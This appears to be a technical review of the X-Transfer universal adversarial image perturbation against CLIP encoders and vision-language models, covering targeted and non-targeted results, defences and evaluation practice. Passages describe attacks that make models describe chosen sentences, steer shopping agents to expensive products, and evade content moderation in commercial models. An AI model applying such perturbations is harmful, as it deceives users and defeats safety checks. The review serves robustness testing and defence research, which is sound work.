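BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same encoder, but BLIP-2 loses more than twice as much of its MSCOCO caption score. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA also share an encoder, and OpenFlamingo loses nearly twice as much as LLaVA. The encoder alone therefore doesn't determine the damage. This is compatible with the LLaVA tests in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, where the encoder largely determined whether a perturbation transferred, because the rest of the system can still affect how much disturbed image features change the final text.

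Image resolution may account for some of the gap between BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Huang and colleagues stretched the 224-pixel pattern to 364 pixels for BLIP-2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4, which changes the scale of its details relative to the encoder's patches. But they list 224 pixels for both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, so resolution can't explain the gap between those two. The models also differ in their language models, their training data and the networks that connect the language model to the encoder, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

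The captions give some idea of what the scores mean. For a photograph of a river in the mountains, the attacked LLaVA wrote "A book cover with a picture of a river and a building." BLIP-2 also called the perturbed picture a book cover but did not mention the river. In several other examples, the models described album covers with garbled titles, perhaps because of the letter-like fragments in the perturbation.

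X-Transfer leads in 15 of the 16 combinations, so Huang and colleagues' claim on the project's web page of better performance in "almost all settings" is accurate. The exception is MiniGPT-4 on VizWiz, where X-Transfer's ASR is 4.0%, lower than that of five of the six earlier methods, including TRM-UAP at 8.7%. Some VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photograph, and the accepted answer to them is "unanswerable". A model that gives this answer more often when the image is perturbed would gain points on those questions, which could hide some of the damage. The published results don't show whether MiniGPT-4 did this.

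A larger pool also helps the attack less on question answering than on captioning. When the pool grows from 32 to 64 encoders, the average ASR over the four VLMs rises from 37.2% to 43.9% on MSCOCO and from 32.4% to 37.5% on Flickr30K. It stays at about 33% on OK-VQA and falls from 41.1% to 38.3% on VizWiz, with a drop for each of the four models. These drops may be noise, since some are small and each comes from a single reported pattern. Even so, the results don't support the idea that doubling the pool makes every task easier to disrupt.

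BLIP-2 has the largest gain on MSCOCO captions, from 52.9% to 64.1%. This may be partly because the Large pool adds an encoder with the same EVA design as BLIP-2's. But MiniGPT-4, which uses the same encoder as BLIP-2, gained only four points. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, whose OpenAI encoder has no such counterpart, gained 6.2 and 5.4 points, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on adding a similar encoder.

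### Steering models towards a chosen sentence

For the targeted version, Huang and colleagues tried ten target sentences, including "A great white shark flying over a bridge". For classification, they added the target sentence as an extra class and counted an attack as successful if the encoder placed the perturbed image closest to that sentence. Unlike the non-targeted ASR, which measures lost accuracy, this rate counts only images matched to the target.

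With the 64-encoder pool, the average success rate over the nine encoders, eight datasets and ten targets is 80.4%. It is 100.0% on CIFAR-10, where the target competes with only ten class names, and 57.2% on ImageNet, where it competes with 1,000. The ImageNet result is more impressive, because a random guess would hit the target about once in a thousand attempts. The results are less dramatic for image retrieval. When Huang and colleagues perturbed one image in a collection of 3,900 and searched for the target sentence, that image ranked 168th on average, which is in the top 5%. A user who reads only the first page of results would often miss it.

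To find out whether VLMs repeat the target in their captions, they used BLEU-4, a measure from machine translation. It counts how many of a caption's single words, word pairs, three-word runs and four-word runs also occur in the reference text. If $p_n$ is the share of matching runs of length n, then

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where B is a penalty for captions shorter than the reference. The result usually appears on a scale from 0 to 100.

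For the flying shark, BLIP-2 wrote "A photo of a shark flying over a city". Five of its nine words match the target, as do three of its eight two-word runs, two of its seven three-word runs and one of its six four-word runs, which gives a BLEU-4 score of about 32. LLaVA's caption, "A shark is flying over a city", means almost the same, but none of its four-word runs match, so the basic formula gives it zero when it is scored on its own. BLEU-4 can therefore give a successful attack a low score.

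Average BLEU-4 ranges from 9.6 to 17.8 across the three pools, four VLMs and two caption datasets. These scores don't support Huang and colleagues' statement that the responses "closely match" the target, if that refers to wording. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report 39.3 for BLIP's captions of unperturbed MSCOCO images (BLIP is a predecessor of BLIP-2). That test is easier because each image has about five human captions to match instead of one target sentence, but the comparison still suggests that the VLMs seldom reproduce the attacker's sentence.

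The targeted perturbation often seems to transfer the topic of the target sentence rather than its full meaning. When the target was a threat to destroy someone's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with luggage and bags, and BLIP-2 wrote "I am of destruction". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. To measure that, another VLM could judge whether each description in a whole dataset expresses the attacker's sentence. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a similar judge for non-targeted attacks, to check whether the attacked model's description matches the original image.

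Targeted patterns can also do more general damage than non-targeted ones. On MSCOCO captions, they raise the ASR from 53.3% to 70.7% for OpenFlamingo, from 29.6% to 45.9% for LLaVA and from 28.6% to 40.2% for MiniGPT-4, probably because a caption about a shark shares fewer words with the correct one than a caption about a book cover with a river on it. But they lower the ASR from 64.1% to 52.2% for BLIP-2, and from 40.3% to 15.4% for LLaVA on VizWiz.

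### Measurements by other groups

*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) uses X-Transfer as a baseline for its own universal attack, which targets VLMs that take several images at once. The main comparison includes X-Transfer on one model, Mantis-CLIP, with five sets of questions. X-Transfer's success rate ranges from 22.4% to 62.2% and averages 47.1%, compared with 48.9% for ETU and 71.9% for LAMP. Taken at face value, these results show no advantage for X-Transfer over ETU.

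The comparison is hard to interpret. Ishmam and colleagues computed LAMP's perturbations with white-box access to Mantis-CLIP, the victim model, but they do not state which encoders they used for X-Transfer. If they recomputed X-Transfer's perturbation on Mantis-CLIP alone, they tested its objective without its pool of surrogate encoders. They also define the success rate as the percentage of perturbed examples with incorrect outputs, which may include questions the model already gets wrong without an attack.

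Other figures in *LAMP* look unreliable as new measurements. Its X-Transfer results for LLaVA, 29.6% on MSCOCO captions and 31.5% on OK-VQA, match those Huang and colleagues published, so Ishmam and colleagues probably copied them. In a test of defences, the appendix gives 56.33% and 20.21% for X-Transfer, but the main text gives the same two numbers for a different attack, so at least one attribution must be wrong.

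No one appears to have published an independent re-run of the X-Transfer evaluation, on either the nine encoders or the four VLMs. Zhang and colleagues compare their attack with AdvCLIP, ETU and C-PGC on several of the same encoders, but not with X-Transfer.

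## Testing a model or a defence against transferred perturbations

An evaluator can test a model against X-Transfer without running the optimisation, because Huang and colleagues released their finished perturbations, both non-targeted and targeted, in an open-source Python package called X-TransferBench. The package also contains the perturbations from every variant of the six earlier methods, and scripts for the paper's classification, retrieval, captioning and question-answering tests. The evaluator loads a perturbation by name (the non-targeted 64-encoder one is `xtransfer_large_linf_eps12_non_targeted`) and applies it to a batch of images with one more line of code. What the result shows depends on how the evaluator sets up the test.

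### Setting up the test

The result measures transfer only if the victim's encoder was not in the surrogate pool. Huang and colleagues list every encoder by architecture, training dataset and OpenCLIP identifier. The architecture alone is not enough to identify an encoder, because OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is in none of the pools, while the Large pool has ten ViT-L/14 encoders trained on other data. For a VLM, the evaluator has to find out which encoder its developers started from. For example, SigLIP's SO400M encoder is in the Mid and Large pools but not in the Base pool, so a VLM that uses it should be tested with the pattern from the 16-encoder Base pool, even though that pattern is weaker.

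The earlier methods need the same check. Huang and colleagues leave OpenAI's ViT-B/16 out of the per-victim results they chart for ETU and C-PGC, which used it as a surrogate.

To reproduce the conditions of the VLM tests, an evaluator should resize and crop each image as the model does, stretch the 224-pixel pattern to the same size, add it before the model normalises the pixel values, and clip the result to the valid range. Some interpolation methods can push the stretched pattern past the 12/255 limit, so its range is worth checking. Some VLMs cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately. For these models, the evaluator has to choose between stretching one pattern across the whole image and adding a copy to every tile. Adding a copy to every tile is closer to how X-Transfer computes the pattern.

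An attacker who can only upload a file has less control, because the service may shrink or compress the image afterwards. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, measured how such changes affect an image-specific attack on AI agents that shop from screenshots. The attack makes an agent choose an expensive product when the user asked for the cheapest. Strong JPEG compression lowered its success rate from 82% to 72%, and blurring lowered it to 68%. These figures don't carry over directly to X-Transfer, but they are a reason to test perturbed images after upload as well as with their exact pixel values.

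Some of the damage may come from the size of the change rather than its pattern. The evaluator can measure how much by adding noise of equal size, for instance by randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 12/255. Shuffling the pixels of the X-Transfer pattern gives a closer control, since it keeps the values but destroys the structure. In the shopping test, random noise raised the rate of wrong choices only from 4% to 7%. Huang and colleagues report no such control, but their nine encoders lost only about 3% of their accuracy on average to AdvCLIP's patterns. This suggests that noise explains little of X-Transfer's effect on those encoders, though another victim model may be more sensitive to it.

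The evaluator should report the clean score, the score with noise and the score under attack, not just the attack success rate (ASR). Running several patterns, including targeted ones, also makes sense because targeted patterns sometimes damaged captions more than the non-targeted pattern did.

### Two adversarially fine-tuned encoders

Huang and colleagues tested two defended CLIP encoders. Other researchers had fine-tuned them on images perturbed within an L-infinity budget of 2/255, one using TeCoA and the other using FARE. TeCoA uses labelled images and trains the encoder to match each perturbed image with the text for its correct class. FARE needs no labels because it trains the encoder to give each perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image.

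The table shows the average ASR over the eight classification datasets. The column for ordinary encoders gives the results for the nine victims with the 64-encoder pool.

| Perturbation | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 12/255 | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| L2 | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The paper doesn't specify which pool was used for the FARE and TeCoA results, but it was probably the Large pool, because the patch results are very close to that pool's.

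Fine-tuning clearly helps against the standard L-infinity pattern, even though that pattern's budget is six times the one used in training. But it makes the encoder less accurate on clean images. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured this cost for versions of CLIP ViT-B/32. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, reproduce their results for five datasets, which average as follows:

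| Encoder | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an image-specific attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 67.1% | 0.2% |
| FARE | 1/255 | 59.1% | 3.4% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 57.8% | 6.5% |
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 50.8% | 9.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 47.8% | 13.0% |

FARE lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, and TeCoA lowers it by 16 to 19. These figures come from different encoders than the ones Huang and colleagues tested, so the exact drop for those may differ.

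Because ASR is a share of the clean score, it doesn't show how much clean accuracy a defence loses. On the Stanford Cars dataset, *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports clean accuracies of 52.1% for the original CLIP, 38.7% for a FARE encoder and 20.9% for a TeCoA encoder. The L-infinity pattern has a similar ASR against both defences on this dataset, removing 4.5% of FARE's accuracy and 4.2% of TeCoA's. With clean scores like these, FARE would still classify far more of the attacked cars correctly.

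### How large are the L2 perturbations and patches?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned encoders remain vulnerable to L2 perturbations and patches, probably because their training covered only L-infinity attacks. Another possible explanation is that these perturbations are larger, since the attacker can accept a higher size penalty in return for a stronger effect.

For the L2 version, the attacker minimises

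$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) + c\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The weight c is 0.025 for the Base pool, 0.02 for the Mid pool and 0.015 for the Large pool. An L-infinity pattern that changes all 150,528 values by the full 12/255 has an L2 norm of 18.3, which would cost 0.46 with the Base weight. With the Large weight, the same cost allows a norm of about 30. The L2 pattern may therefore be larger overall than the L-infinity pattern, as well as less evenly spread. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could scale the L2 pattern down to a norm of 18.3 and repeat the test.

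The patch version replaces part of the image instead of adding to it:

$$x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x$$

Here Δ is the patch's pattern, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 hides the original pixel completely, and 0 leaves it unchanged. The attacker optimises both the pattern and the mask to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(m,\Delta) + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\big(\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big)$$

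The term $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, so it grows with the area and opacity of the patch. TV, or total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The weight α falls from 0.00003 for the Base pool to 0.00002 for the Mid pool and 0.00001 for the Large pool. A 224 by 224 mask has 50,176 values, so hiding the entire image adds about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 to the loss, respectively. Since an unchanged image has a similarity of 1, hiding all of it gives a lower loss than leaving it alone if the similarity falls below 0.5 with the Large weight, or below −0.5 with the Base weight. A uniform mask also has no total variation, so it avoids the penalty that a small patch incurs at its edges. The Large settings could therefore produce a patch that covers most or all of the image.

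This seems to have happened. On ordinary encoders, the patch's average ASR rises only six points from the Base pool (49.9%) to the Mid pool, then jumps to 96.0% with the Large pool. On STL10, it rises from 15.3% with the Mid pool to 89.7% with the Large pool. An encoder with a clean accuracy of 97% would have the same 89.7% ASR if it guessed among ten equal classes. On MSCOCO, the ASR reaches 100.0% for finding captions and 99.9% for finding images.

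If the patch hides the picture, no encoder can classify it, and the attack success rate of about 96% is not evidence of weaknesses in FARE or TeCoA. Huang and colleagues do not report the patch's area. An evaluator can measure it by averaging the mask's values, then test a plain grey patch with the same mask to see how much accuracy the model loses because part of the picture is covered.

### Why a fixed pattern is a weak test of a defence

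A defence can pass X-TransferBench without being robust. Since the patterns are public, a developer could detect a known pattern and subtract it, or fine-tune a model on images that contain it. Either measure would give excellent results against that pattern but might do nothing against a new one. Results can mislead even when the developer has never seen the benchmark, because Huang and colleagues computed the patterns mostly on ordinary, undefended encoders, and the patterns exploit weaknesses that those encoders share. A defended encoder may have lost these weaknesses but have others.

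The fine-tuned encoders show that low ASR on a fixed pattern is compatible with near-total failure under a different attack. The fixed L-infinity pattern removed only 13.4% of FARE's accuracy and 6.6% of TeCoA's. In the tests on ViT-B/32, image-specific attacks with a third of that budget removed 88.7% of the accuracy of the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and 72.9% of the corresponding TeCoA encoder's. This gap has several causes, since the encoders and datasets differ and fooling an encoder is harder with a universal perturbation than with an image-specific one.

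A more informative test would compute a new universal perturbation against the defence. The evaluator can add the defended encoder to the surrogate pool, run X-Transfer again and test the new perturbation on images not used to compute it. This gives the attacker white-box access. For a black-box version, the evaluator could apply the same defence to several other encoders, use those as surrogates and keep the real victim out of the pool. X-Transfer needs little compute when it picks one encoder per step. Huang and colleagues report 0.3 GPU-days for such a run on the Base pool, compared with 8.0 for one that uses all 16 encoders. Making several defended encoders would take additional compute. If a small pool produces a weak attack, that doesn't show the defence is robust, because more surrogates may strengthen the attack.

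### Defences that work at test time

Some recent defences alter each incoming image and leave the encoder's parameters unchanged. They need no fine-tuning, but their published results come mostly from tests against image-specific attacks, and there are reasons to doubt that these results hold for universal perturbations.

Xing and colleagues developed test-time counterattack (TTC), which tries to undo a perturbation by adding another one. It starts by adding random noise n to the image and measuring how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

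$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Xing and colleagues observed that small amounts of noise move the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, which they call "false stability". If τ is below 0.2, TTC takes two optimisation steps that push the image's embedding away from its current position, with a budget of 4/255. Otherwise, it adds only the random noise. In the ViT-B/32 comparison above, TTC raises accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 23.9% and lowers clean accuracy from 67.1% to 64.4%. Clean accuracy can fall much further on other datasets. On ImageNet, it falls from 59.7% to 32.4% in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Their own variant, which explores more varied directions for the counterattack, has a clean accuracy of 41.9% on ImageNet and an accuracy under attack of 24.6%, compared with 13.1% for TTC.

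The test for false stability may not detect an X-Transfer pattern. Xing and colleagues observed false stability in images optimised against the same encoder that receives them, whereas a transferred pattern comes from other encoders and has not settled into a stable position for the victim encoder. Researchers also disagree about whether a small response to noise indicates an attack. Jiang and colleagues treat a large response as a sign of attack, and Kim and Um found that the response can rise or fall as attacks get stronger, depending on the dataset.

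Kim and Um's method, Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack (MAC), creates several versions of the image by slightly rotating, shifting and rescaling it, and sometimes adding blur or noise or changing its colours. It computes a counterattack for each version and applies it more strongly if a further random alteration moves the embedding a long way. It then averages the versions' similarities to each class name. On the five datasets above, MAC's accuracy is 36.8% under attack and 66.6% on clean images. On eight other datasets, with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder and a stronger attack, its accuracy under attack is 61.4%, compared with 4.3% for TTC.

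Most of MAC's protection comes from the rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Kim and Um report that removing them cuts accuracy under attack from 45.2% to 6.0% on ten datasets. Small geometric changes may disturb a perturbation closely fitted to one image and one encoder, but a universal pattern could be less sensitive to them. X-Transfer's pattern still badly disrupted BLIP-2's captions after Huang and colleagues stretched it.

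Another warning sign in MAC's results is that, on a dataset of aircraft, it classifies 31.3% of attacked images correctly but only 28.0% of clean ones. One explanation is that the attacker computes each perturbation from the image's correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label, which a counterattack can recover. A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it carries no information about an individual image's label.

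Both TTC and MAC therefore need a direct test with universal perturbations. Xing and colleagues focus on attacks that maximise the classification error for a given image, and the five attacks that Kim and Um describe are all image-specific. One of the five takes the defence into account. It runs the full MAC procedure to compute the model's output, but calculates the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged. This makes the attack feasible, but the gradient is approximate, so a failed attack would not prove that the defence is robust.

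*TTP* (2025) proposes test-time padding, which adds a border to the image to detect attacks. When it detects one, it adapts a trainable border to make the encoder's output more reliable. An image gets no protection if the detector misses the attack, and adapting the border for a clean image flagged by mistake can lower accuracy. An evaluator should therefore measure the detection rate on universal perturbations separately from the final accuracy.

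### Recent commercial models

The VLMs in the X-Transfer tests date from 2023, but perturbations computed on CLIP encoders still affect much newer systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an image-specific attack, O-Attack, on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They perturbed each image to make the model describe a different, chosen image. A language model scored how similar the description of the perturbed image was to that of the chosen image, and an attack counted as successful if the score exceeded 0.5.

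With three CLIP encoders as surrogates and a budget of 16/255, O-Attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average. An earlier attack, M-Attack, reached 36.2% with the same surrogates and budget, so the difference comes from the method, not the number of encoders. M-Attack uses only the final layer of each encoder, while O-Attack matches the chosen image and its captions across several late layers. O-Attack also randomly switches off parts of the encoders during optimisation and penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates than on others. On six of the commercial models, it averaged 60.0% with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four.

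O-Attack's average on those six models was 67.3% at X-Transfer's budget of 12/255. O-Attack could also defeat content moderation, reducing the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 recognised as unsafe from 76.3% to 9.1%. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the attack's success rate, which rose from 64% to 70% on GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort.

These results do not show that one universal pattern would work on the same models, because O-Attack can adapt its perturbation to each image. It takes about four minutes per image on a consumer graphics card. Nie and colleagues cite X-Transfer but do not include it among the six attacks they compare with theirs.

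Qian and Kang include a version of X-Transfer in their shopping test, with a budget of 8/255. It made GPT-4o choose the expensive product in 36% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 32%, compared with 41% and 39% for their own attack. But they say they did not explore universal perturbations, so their version of X-Transfer was probably image-specific too.

They also ran a preliminary test of their own attack on different image encoders. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP-8B, 45% on SigLIP-SO400M and 39% on InternViT-6B. The 82% matches their white-box result, so the lower rates on the other encoders may reflect the loss of white-box access as well as the change of encoder. The test is relevant to X-Transfer because EVA-CLIP and SigLIP are later variants of CLIP. An attack computed on a few models can therefore be much less effective on others, even within the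 wider CLIP family. Transfer also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues reported at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025 that images optimised to make one VLM comply with harmful requests generally failed to do so on others.
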